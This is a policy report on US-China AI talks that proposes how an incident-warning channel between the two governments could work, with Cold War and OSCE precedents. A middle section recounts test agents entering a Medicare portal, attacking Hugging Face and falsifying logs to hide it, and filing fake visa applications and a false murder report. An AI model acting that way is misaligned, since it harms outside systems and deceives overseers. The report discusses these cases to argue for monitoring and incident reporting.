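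The silence is some evidence of a delay. State media reported September's AI discussion within a day, and both governments had reasons to publicise a second one. But officials may have met privately or discussed AI at another meeting. Chinese officials had been reluctant to discuss the schedule before. On 8 October a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend, and Mao referred the question to the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

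A delay would have had an obvious possible cause, because the two governments had fallen out over chips again in the middle of November.

### Suspicion that limits are a trap

Sullivan says that Chinese officials "naturally" regard any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap. Their suspicion is reasonable, since a freeze would most benefit the country that is ahead. At the UN Security Council, China's ambassador Fu Cong urged governments not to stretch the idea of national security too far or put up technological barriers, according to Elbalad's *الصين*.

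Some Americans, in turn, fear that Beijing will plead that it is behind to win concessions, as they think it did when it joined the World Trade Organization and when it negotiated over cyberattacks with the Obama administration. Remler does not oppose talks but wants American negotiators to enter them with "clear-eyed expectations" and their own national interests in mind.

Both sides have less to fear from a rule on what each government tells the other after an accident, because it would not affect the American lead or China's efforts to catch up. American officials can also say that they do not want to hold China down. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that Washington was pursuing "the strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top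 Pentagon official says* (2026). Chinese officials are likely to judge that assurance by what Washington does about chips.

### Chips and trade

Training and running frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips, so export controls on chips are Washington's most direct way to slow Chinese AI. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules against renting chips in data centres abroad, a common way for Chinese companies to get around the controls. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If the United States could fully enforce the controls, China might lose nearly 40% of the computing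 power in that forecast.

China's commerce ministry said the rules broke understandings between the two leaders, and it threatened countermeasures. On 24 November it instead extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which American manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided, but could still act later.

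The American case for the controls also rests on safety. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He has led the AI talks while defending the restrictions that the Chinese side most wants to discuss. To Chinese negotiators, he must seem to be both offering to cooperate on AI and trying to keep them from building it. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Washington needs to take concrete steps to deal with the friction it has introduced.

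Washington has not settled its own position on selling American chips to China either. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured sales, Bessent has been more hawkish, and Trump has acknowledged both views. After Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would not mind selling none. A Chinese negotiator who traded a safety concession for chips could not be sure that Bessent's colleagues would deliver them.

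### Which risks are real, and who is racing

In Geneva, the Americans worried about AI systems that might escape human control. Sullivan thinks such risks seemed abstract to Chinese officials because their country was concentrating on using AI in its economy. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, agrees. He thinks American companies are racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, while China believes in "multiple races", including manufacturing and humanoid robots.

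Some Americans suspect that China's focus on applications might hide a secret AGI programme, according to Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment. He says a simpler explanation is that Chinese companies have much less money. In May, investors valued OpenAI at nearly $800 billion and the leading listed Chinese developers at about $20 billion. Remler doubts that Beijing is uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks, and thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power.

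The gap in perception may have narrowed, since Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control comes close to the concern his officials had dismissed in Geneva. The call doesn't commit him to anything, and "human control" can mean control by the Communist Party as well as control over a machine. But Chinese officials can now discuss runaway AI without contradicting Xi.

The AI race itself discourages talks. Aalok Mehta, also of CSIS, said in May that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of that race would take everything. Trump agreed to talks anyway, but he still opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI.

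Several former American officials told Chow that talks would help the United States compete in AI as well as improve safety, because Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument is persuasive in Congress, but in Beijing it will sound like a plan to gather intelligence. An organiser who wants Chinese engineers to speak openly should promise both sides the same information and avoid promoting the talks as a way to learn about China.

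### Promises that nobody wrote down

The two governments disagreed about what they had agreed to call the technology. In September the White House announced that both sides would use the term "super intelligence". The next day, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to 羊城派's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). Two days later, its spokesman still used "artificial intelligence" when he said that China was willing to continue the dialogue and wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance, as Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports. In the Chinese account of Shenzhen, Xi uses the term "artificial intelligence" and Trump uses "super intelligence".

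A quarrel over a name does little harm, but a similar disagreement over what "major military actions" means could lead each side to accuse the other of cheating when both believed they were keeping their word. The two sides can prevent this by agreeing on a short joint text, in both languages, before anyone speaks to the press. The leaders left some room for this in Shenzhen, where they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice.

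Written agreements are slower, though. The two militaries have been working on a memorandum on preventing accidents since at least September, held up partly by disagreements among American officials, according to The Korea Times.

### What companies have done so far

AI companies took part in unofficial (track-two) meetings with Chinese experts before the governments' talks in Geneva. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. Such talks do not bind anyone, but participants can learn which subjects the other side takes seriously before officials commit themselves in public.

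Scientists have run a parallel series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. In Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers called for "red lines", including a rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Two months later, the official delegates in Geneva failed to agree that the subject was worth discussing. The series met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

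Chinese developers have also made promises at home and abroad. Zhipu AI was among the first 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed the domestic commitments that CAICT released. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and red-team their models.

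These promises give the two countries' engineers a common starting point, but foreign officials cannot check whether they are kept. An American official would learn more if Beijing let a foreign tester confirm that one of the 17 had carried out the red teaming it promised.

Commercial policy has made contact harder. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its services, wherever they were based. The ban protects the company's technology, but it also means Chinese specialists know a leading American developer largely through its publications.

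China and the United States still hold broader "track 1.5" dialogues, which bring together officials and private experts. About 40 officials, scholars and business figures attended one in Beijing on 25 August 2026, hosted by the Chinese Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit (Feng, 2026, *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing*). Its theme was strategic stability in general, but the same format would suit talks on AI.

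### Choices for an organiser

An organiser must first decide whether the talks should be official. Only officials can set up an incident channel or give a company legal permission to share something. But they arrive with instructions, which in Geneva appear to have included raising a complaint about chips. Unofficial experts can test an idea and drop it without embarrassment, and they can keep meeting when their governments fall out, but nobody may act on their conclusions. It makes sense to have them do slow drafting work, such as writing a bilingual list of what counts as a serious incident, and to agree at the start which officials will receive the draft and when they will reply.

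The case for including companies in the talks depends on the subject. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Officials would struggle to settle that without people who have prepared a release. But company staff may not speak frankly in front of their own government, let alone a rival's, and their employers have money at stake. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is one of the strongest American supporters of selling advanced chips to China, so his company would have an interest in the outcome of any talks that touched on exports.

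One way to open talks is to invite engineers from both countries to discuss a narrow question, such as how a developer decides that a model needs another round of red teaming, and to have them leave before officials negotiate. Each government should tell its companies in writing beforehand what they may discuss. Otherwise, an American engineer, for example, may say nothing useful for fear of breaking export law.

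The hardest choice is whether to keep AI talks separate from trade talks. Senior officials with direct access to their presidents lead the trade talks and had already met eight times by September. Beijing also has a reason to attend, because it wants something from Washington on trade. A new forum on AI alone would not automatically get the same attention. But if AI is part of the trade talks, either side can withhold a safety measure as a bargaining chip, or cancel a meeting about AI accidents because of a tariff dispute. Trade officials are also poorly placed to work out what Bessent's military understanding requires.

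The military talks suggest that talks on a separate track can continue during a dispute. Officers from the two countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, two days after the new chip rules, to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. One meeting is limited evidence, and the officers had probably planned it well before the rules. But it went ahead in the same month that the round of AI talks, which trade officials prepared, may have been delayed.

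A mixed arrangement is probably better. Bessent and He could keep political responsibility for the dialogue and report on it to their presidents, while a standing group of technical and defence officials meets on fixed dates, with a rule against raising chips at those meetings. The Chinese side would want an assurance that it could press its complaint about chips in another forum, which the trade talks already provide.

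## Setting up an incident channel that companies supply

An incident channel is an agreed line that one government uses to warn another of a serious AI incident. The United States and China agreed to create one in September 2026, when their trade officials revived the AI talks. Officials can only pass on what a company has noticed and reported, so much of the work of building a channel has to happen inside each country.

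### What Washington and Beijing agreed

Each government published a single sentence about the channel. The White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). A day later, China's State Council published almost the same sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

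The Chinese statements of September added no detail, and most of what the public knows comes from American officials. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, the US side had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. On 10 November, Bessent said in New York that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He said the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In his description, each government would give swift notice of incidents involving its own models, which is a narrower task than reporting everything it sees on the internet.

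Washington has also limited how far the arrangement may grow. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A line between two offices would stay within that limit, but an international body that collected incident reports probably would not.

By 17 November neither government had announced who would staff the channel, which incidents would trigger a warning or what should happen after one, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). They also had not told companies what to supply or whether a warning would name them. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be an obvious occasion to publish some terms.

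### What the 1963 hotline settled

Some press reports compared the new channel to the nuclear hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Americans needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long Soviet message. The two governments signed a memorandum to set up the hotline in June 1963, and the line was working 71 days later. An annex to the memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio link, the equipment and the languages.

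The hotline carried text so that a leader would have a written message to consider instead of a hasty translation over the telephone. Each side encrypted its messages with commercial machines and single-use keys, so neither had to show the other its secret ciphers. Operators sent test messages around the clock and would have noticed a fault quickly.

President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow in June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war. He said the aircraft leaving a US carrier were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. A warning about an AI incident would similarly aim to explain an alarming event before the other government settles on a worse explanation.

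The 1963 memorandum did not list the events that called for a message. In 1971, the two countries first promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear detonation. An AI version of that promise would depend on reports from companies.

### Detection by the company

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. According to EconoTimes, the agent was running in an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached records tied to individual patients. OpenAI learned of the entry in August, at least 44 days after it happened. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days after learning of the entry and 84 days after the entry itself.

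In a larger attack in July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report relayed by VOA. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely source.

Anthropic was slow to notice a less serious incident. One of its test models submitted one visa application through the US State Department's website in May and 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. The department processed none of them. Anthropic discovered this and other incidents, including a false murder report to the Philadelphia police, only in late September, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

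| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | 18 June | August |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, four days after the victim disclosed it |
| Anthropic agents' visa applications | May and August | Late September |

No channel between governments could have carried a prompt warning in these cases, because the companies had nothing to report yet. If the victim in July had been a Chinese platform, Chinese investigators would have spent a week studying a coordinated attack from American computers. If they had asked the US government about it, officials might honestly have denied any involvement, and the denial would have looked like a lie once OpenAI traced the agents. Until every developer has checked, the safe reply is that the government doesn't know yet.

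Developers can shorten the delay by monitoring agents live, as UK AISI wished it had done in its own July test, and by storing logs where agents cannot alter them. Victims' reports of strange traffic can also shorten it if a government keeps round-the-clock contacts at every developer and asks each one whether the traffic came from its agents. A developer can answer yes or no without disclosing anything about its model.

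This method works less well for open models. A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot see what other people do with them, so the first to notice an incident will often be the victim or the company that rents out the computers running the model. Most leading Chinese models are open, while the leading American companies run their best models themselves. American companies might therefore supply most of the early warnings, and Beijing should not take this as proof that American models are more dangerous.

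### The report to the company's own government

The US government began to demand incident reports on 9 October, when the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, declared that developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*). The task force wanted companies to report immediately, help the organisations affected and cooperate with law enforcement. According to RMF24, it described notification as a national security duty and "not optional". It also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

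The statement was probably not a legal order, though it sounded like one. The task force named no penalties and no way of checking compliance. Eight days later its head, Jay Clayton, said it was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days, until February 2027, to send its recommendations to Trump. For now, Clayton is relying on the voluntary White House accord of September and on companies' reluctance to anger the administration.

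California has a binding rule, but it covers few incidents. Since January 2026 the state has required frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to its emergency services office within 15 days, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. An incident in which an agent entered a statistics portal and hurt nobody would probably not qualify. The state office also has no channel to the Chinese government.

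China has stricter deadlines. Under national rules in force since 1 November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a significant cyber incident within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause sends the basic facts first and adds the rest later. Officials can punish late or false reports, but they may be lenient with an operator that took reasonable precautions and reported on time.

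These Chinese deadlines apply to the organisation that runs the damaged network. If a Chinese developer's AI agent broke into a hospital in Ohio, the developer might not have to tell Beijing. China's AI regulations also require reports, but the 2023 rules on generative AI mainly concern illegal content. So neither country has a national rule that clearly requires a company to report when its own model causes trouble abroad, which is the case that matters most to the channel.

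A useful reporting duty would require a quick first notice, perhaps within 24 hours of discovery, and a fuller report later. OpenAI would have missed the 24-hour deadline in the Medicare case by at least nine days. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have helped during the six weeks or more before OpenAI discovered the incident, so the law would also need to require monitoring.

A civilian agency would be a better recipient for the reports than Clayton's task force, as long as it passed urgent cases to him. Clayton described the task force as "the cop on the beat". A company may hesitate to admit an incident to an office that acts as police, so it will want the legal protection that security researchers have proposed for good-faith reports. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, and Beijing will suspect that any office under an intelligence chief also collects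 information for spying.

### A threshold for passing reports on

A government cannot forward every report to its rival. Suppose American companies file 200 reports a year, of which four are grave enough to matter to China. Officials use a filter that passes on 90% of the grave reports and 5% of the rest:

- grave reports passed on: 0.9 × 4 = 3.6
- other reports passed on: 0.05 × 196 = 9.8

China would receive about 13 alerts a year, and only about a quarter of them would concern grave incidents. The filter rarely misjudges a report, but most alerts would still be false alarms because minor reports outnumber grave ones by 49 to one. The filter would also miss a grave incident about once every two and a half years.

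Officials could make the filter stricter. If it passed on 1% of the minor reports and 70% of the grave ones, China would receive about five alerts a year, nearly 60% of them grave. But the filter would miss more than one grave incident a year. A stronger duty to report at home would instead lead to more alerts about minor incidents. If companies filed 400 reports, still with only four grave ones, the original filter would produce about 23 alerts, and only 15% would be grave.

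The experts VOA interviewed suggest different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of the Brookings Institution, distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

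The choice of trigger would have mattered in both OpenAI cases. If the Medicare portal had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's probably would not have, since the agent apparently did little damage. Triolo's trigger covers intrusions in either country, so it would also have required Washington to warn Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, an American company. Chan's might not have, although a warning would have been useful to Beijing because Chinese developers publish models on the platform and would have wanted to know whether the agents had tampered with them.

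Nuclear safety offers a better model for the trigger. In April 1986 the Soviet Union kept quiet about the Chernobyl accident until Swedish instruments detected the radiation. Governments then agreed on a convention that requires notice when an accident may release radiation across a border and could affect another state's safety. A similar AI rule would require a warning when an incident has reached or might reach another country's systems and officials there could mistake it for an attack. The amount of damage would determine how senior an official receives the warning. A Chinese version of the Medicare case would require a low-level warning, because an unexplained intruder in a ministry's system can cause alarm even if it takes nothing.

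### The technical desk

Someone must be available at any hour to decide whether an incident meets the threshold. Triolo told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The channel is currently part of the trade talks, and China's commerce ministry listed it among the results of consultations led by He and Bessent, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two officials can give it political support, but a treasury does not normally employ people who can read an AI agent's logs.

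The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem and agreed in 1987 to set up nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchanged routine notices in fixed formats. The American centre, in the State Department, operates around the clock. An AI desk could copy this and borrow engineers from national cyber incident response teams. CAISI knows the models better than any other American agency, but it has a small budget and an uncertain future.

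Engineers who can telephone the developer would also improve the alerts. Return to the 13 reports that passed the first filter, and suppose the desk spends a few hours on each. It keeps 95% of the grave ones and 20% of the others:

- grave alerts sent: 0.95 × 3.6 = 3.4
- other alerts sent: 0.2 × 9.8 = 2.0

China would then receive between five and six alerts a year, and almost two-thirds would be grave. The two checks together would miss about 0.6 grave incidents a year, half as many as the strict filter. These figures assume that the desk and the filter make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading report from the company, the second check will add much less.

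The developer's main duty at this stage is to have someone on call who understands the system and has the authority to stop it. A press officer or a lawyer could not tell the desk whether the agents are still running. The desk should let the developer correct the facts in a draft alert, but not veto the alert.

### A message that reveals no weakness

A warning has to help the other government protect itself without showing it how to attack. The desks could agree on a short form in both languages.

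| Subject | Include | Leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Event | When it began and whether it has stopped | How the agent got in |
| Systems | Which networks it may have reached | Unfixed flaws in software that both countries use |
| Model | That a model from the sender's country was involved | Its design and the safeguard that failed |
| Cause | Accident, misuse or unknown, and how sure the sender is | The developer's internal evidence |
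| Protection | Internet addresses to block and accounts to close | The developer's own security arrangements |

Such a message about the Hugging Face attack could have included the dates, the addresses the agents used, and a statement that OpenAI had stopped them. None of this would have helped anyone repeat the attack.

Withholding news of a flaw leaves the recipient exposed until someone fixes it. But American officials have a particular reason to be cautious about sharing it, because since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in network products to its industry ministry within two days, and Western researchers fear that state hackers learn of them. American agencies also sometimes keep flaws for their own use. The sender could alert the software's maker at once and tell the rival government only when a fix is ready. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how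 well it protects sensitive information. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

The first message should also be short because early facts are often wrong. A company may count 10 affected systems on Monday and 50 on Wednesday. If the sender marks each statement as confirmed, likely or unknown, it can correct the count later without appearing to have lied.

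### Getting an answer

Chinese officials have often left American crisis calls unanswered. After a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach someone in Beijing who would speak to them. China froze top-level military talks and other dialogue in 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi angered Beijing by visiting Taiwan, according to BenarNews' *US, China rebuild military-to-military contacts, as Beijing warns about Taiwan*. The freeze was still in place when China refused the American call during the 2023 balloon crisis.

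Washington and Beijing have spent several years repairing military communication lines that failed when they needed them. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore high-level military contact (Stars and Stripes, 2024). In August 2024 the two sides agreed to contact between theatre commanders, the officers who run operations in a region. Trump and Xi's governments agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

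A Chinese official who answers before the leadership has decided what happened takes a personal risk, and Beijing can also use silence to show displeasure. Better equipment will not solve either problem, but the two governments can ask less of the person who answers. The first reply could state only that the desk has received the message and when it will write again. A junior engineer could send that without committing the government to any view of the incident.

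The second reply, perhaps within a day, should report whether the recipient has seen the same activity on its own networks. This would also help the developer, since OpenAI or Anthropic may not know every system its agents reached. The two desks should exchange test messages every day. If one desk stopped answering, the other government would learn of the problem before a crisis and could arrange to use its embassy instead.

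The governments should also promise to keep the channel open when they suspend other talks. Beijing might break the promise, as the 2022 freeze suggests. The 1963 hotline kept working through wars in which Washington and Moscow supported opposite sides, but those two governments had set it up just after coming close to nuclear war and knew how dangerous it could be not to communicate. The US and Chinese governments have not had a comparable experience with AI.

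### False alarms, disbelief and misuse

Most of the minor alerts in the threshold example would be accurate reports of incidents that turned out not to matter, but after nine of them an official may give the tenth little attention. Severity levels would help, as would requiring the sender to close every alert with a short account of how the incident ended. Each desk could then see how often the other's urgent alerts had been justified, and the two could adjust the threshold once a year.

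Convincing the other government that an incident was an accident is harder, because a government that attacked on purpose would also call the attack an accident. EconoTimes summarises an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in which Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. One of them could misread a technical failure as an attack.

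An early warning is more believable than a late one because it would spoil a real attack. Suppose an American agent enters a Chinese government network, and China would put the chance of an accident at 30% without a warning. If a warning arrives before China has noticed the intrusion, China might assume that Washington would send one that early after 60% of accidents but only 10% of attacks. By the method used earlier for inspections, the chance of an accident rises to 72%. If the warning arrives after China has announced the intrusion, the figures might be 90% and 80%, since almost anyone would claim an accident by then. The chance then rises only to about 33%.

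OpenAI identified its agents in July, after the victim disclosed the incident, and a rival government would have given that identification little weight. A company can make a late explanation more credible by publishing hashes of its logs as it creates them and letting an independent investigator examine the logs afterwards.

Either government could also misuse the channel. It could send a false alert to make its rival shut down an important system, or ask detailed questions about an invented incident to learn how the other side monitors its networks. It might use a genuine alert for publicity. If Beijing disclosed an accident through the channel and an American official then cited it in a speech about chip controls, Beijing would probably not disclose another.

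The two governments can reduce these risks with a few written rules. An alert should not count as an admission of legal responsibility, and the recipient should not publish it without the sender's consent, except to warn people in danger. The recipient should never have to shut anything down because of an alert alone. A desk should be free to decline a question without giving a reason. These rules would not stop a government from deceiving its rival, so each side still has to check an alert against its own evidence before acting on it.

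Companies also need protection from the harm an alert could do them. If an alert named the developer, the rival government could ban the developer's products, and competitors could use the incident to win its customers. The first message can usually leave the name out, although the victim may need it later to claim compensation or get the developer's help. In the Hugging Face case, a victim could not have cleaned up properly without OpenAI's help.

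The desks could practise on old incidents before they handle a new one. Experts told VOA that an initial exchange about recent incidents, safety practices and each side's view of the risks would show that both governments were serious. American and Chinese engineers could each write the warning they would have sent about the Medicare entry and the Hugging Face attack, using only what the company knew on a given day, and then compare drafts. Both incidents are public, so the exercise would reveal few secrets. It would show whether the two desks agree on what counts as a serious incident, and how many days each would have waited for a company to report anything.

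## Checking whether trust has grown

Trust is a belief about another government's intentions, so nobody can measure it directly. Officials infer it from behaviour, and the behaviour that gets the most publicity is often the least informative. So far the US-Chinese incident channel has produced two public sentences and some friendly remarks, but no publicly known warning. A government that meant to ignore the channel could have done as much. As in the worked example of the inspection, evidence barely changes the odds that a government is hostile if a hostile government would supply it just as readily.

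### Better evidence than a signature

A government gives stronger evidence of good faith when it keeps a promise against its own interests. Suppose an American AI model broke into a Chinese bank's computers, and Washington warned Beijing before the bank noticed. The warning would embarrass the developer and might drive away its customers, so a government that had joined the warning channel only for show would probably keep quiet. A warning about an incident already in the newspapers is much weaker evidence. Reviewers should therefore separately count the warnings that told the recipient something new.

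Reviewers can also learn from how quickly a company reports an incident, if they separate the time it took to discover the incident from the time it then took to tell the government. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's slowness to discover the intrusion suggests weak monitoring. Its slowness to tell the Australian government could reflect reluctance, legal caution or time spent checking facts, and only reluctance has much to do with trust.

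Access that survives a dispute is better evidence of trust than access in quiet times. British testers regained access to OpenAI's models after the autumn dispute with Washington, but only after a minister lobbied for it. Between rival states, a comparable sign would be a round of AI talks going ahead on schedule in a month when Washington tightened its chip rules. As far as outsiders can tell, the round due in November did not meet that standard.

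The most convincing sign that trust has grown would be a change in what each side prepares for. A government that expects an attack pays for guards, spare systems and rehearsals. Chinese officers might, for example, stop assuming in their exercises that any unexplained AI intrusion came from the American military. This would be strong evidence of trust because they would be in danger if they were wrong. Outsiders can look for such changes in doctrine, budgets and exercises, but the most revealing plans are secret, and a government may change its plans for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of money.

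Changes in the number of warnings are hard to interpret when the numbers are small. If the channel carries five warnings a year on average, chance alone will produce three or fewer in about one year out of four, so a fall from five to three would be almost no evidence of a real change. Fewer warnings could also mean fewer incidents or more concealment. The count becomes useful when reviewers compare it with incidents that came to light in other ways. If ten such incidents met the agreed threshold and the channel had carried warnings of only two, at least one participant was withholding warnings.

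### Inspections from Stockholm to the war in Ukraine

Europe has the longest record of confidence-building measures. According to *Success or Failure* (Lachowski and Rotfeld, 2002), the voluntary Helsinki measures of 1975 had almost no effect when the Soviet Union massed troops near Poland in 1981 to intimidate the Solidarity movement. In 1986 the same states agreed in Stockholm on stronger, politically binding rules that covered Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals and allowed on-site inspections that a host could not refuse. The Soviet Union had never accepted such inspections before.

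A British defence minister told Parliament that there had been nine inspections by April 1988 (Hansard, 1988). The Soviet Union had inspected three NATO exercises and East Germany one, while the United States had inspected three Warsaw Pact exercises and Britain two. No evidence of non-compliance had emerged.

Those figures show that the states kept the rules, but not that the rules improved relations. Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in 1985 and begun to open up Soviet politics. His policy may have led to both the inspections and the better relations, in which case the inspections might have done little to improve them.

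Hughes (2024), in *Is security still the chiefest enemy*, finds little indication that the Cold War measures gave states confidence in each other's benign intent. He gives three reasons. First, the two sides bargained competitively and left gaps in what they revealed. In 1989, for example, there were complaints that Soviet units used special names during exercises, which made it harder for observers to identify the troops they were watching. Second, the two sides came to assess military capability instead of intent. Third, the rules did not keep up with new technology.

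NATO had wanted more than trust from the start. One aim it listed in 1983, which Hughes quotes in his notes, was to make it hard for Warsaw Pact countries to launch a successful attack without breaking the rules. By that standard, the measures could succeed even if neither side came to like the other, because a state preparing to attack would have to break the rules visibly.

The Vienna Document of 1990 added exchanges of military budgets, a communications network and a procedure for questioning unusual military activity. States revised it several times, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which now has 57 members, oversees it. While the 1999 version applied, members made around 150 inspection and evaluation visits a year, according to the OSCE's *Meeting of the Heads of Verification Centres*.

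Most of those visits took place in peacetime, and the rules worked less well during wars. Russia did not announce its troop concentrations when it began its first war in Chechnya in 1994, arguing that the rules did not apply to a domestic crisis and that the media made the conflict transparent enough. NATO also withheld access during the Kosovo conflict in 1999, when Russian inspectors complained that they could not enter areas of Macedonia and Albania where American forces were based. The United States feared that Russia would pass on what the inspectors saw, apparently to Belgrade. Lachowski and Rotfeld report that Germany found the American argument about Macedonia rather unconvincing.

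NATO members complained that after 2014 Russia also exploited the document's loopholes. In a chapter of *OSCE Insights 2023*, edited by Friesendorf and Kartsonaki (2024), Gabriela Rosa Hernández describes how Russia allegedly split large exercises into smaller ones and called some of them surprise drills, which let it avoid a 13,000-troop limit. A developer could similarly avoid an AI threshold by reporting one large incident as several small ones.

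The sequence before the invasion of Ukraine shows what a refusal can reveal:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Spring 2021 | Russia massed troops near Ukraine and denied that it had to explain them, but accepted a Swiss inspection |
| January 2022 | Russia suspended inspections, citing Covid-19 |
| Early February 2022 | Latvian officials disclosed that Russia had refused their request to inspect |
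| 14 February 2022 | Russia stayed away from a meeting about its and Belarus's troop movements |
| 24 February 2022 | Russia began its full-scale invasion |

The Vienna Document did not prevent the war. The German research institute SWP points out in *The OSCE as a Yardstick for Multilateral Security* (2025) that its rules were not designed to stop a war of aggression. Rosa Hernández argues that they still helped to give warning. Russia's refusals gave other governments something public to cite, although the troops were already visible and Covid-19 gave Moscow a partly plausible excuse. By contrast, nobody in 2021 could have learned from the Swiss inspection what Russia would do in 2022.

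Russia withheld its annual military data in 2022 and 2023. It blamed the Czech Republic for suspending its commitments towards Russia, and Ukraine for refusing to take part. In *Russia Reneges on Military Data Sharing Commitment*, Rosa Hernández (2023) reports that 50 states had filed on time by February 2023, four had filed late, and two had not filed for years. An official could have announced that 88% of members had met their obligation, even though the state with the largest army in the war had provided nothing. The Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had already said that verification without trust becomes "a source of intelligence information".

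The Security and Human Rights Monitor (2024) describes the Vienna Document as "not operational" during the war, but SWP, which interviewed military advisers and OSCE staff, found that regional inspections and joint exercises still took place every week. Both can be right, because the document no longer lets Russia and NATO check on each other but many other states still use it. Some states near Russia still follow the procedures but withhold sensitive data from certain members.

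### Ships, laboratories and cyber contacts

Before the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement of May 1972, ships and aircraft from the two navies had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement required them to keep clear of each other's formations, not to simulate attacks, and to give notice of dangerous exercises. Naval officers from both countries met every year to discuss what had gone wrong.

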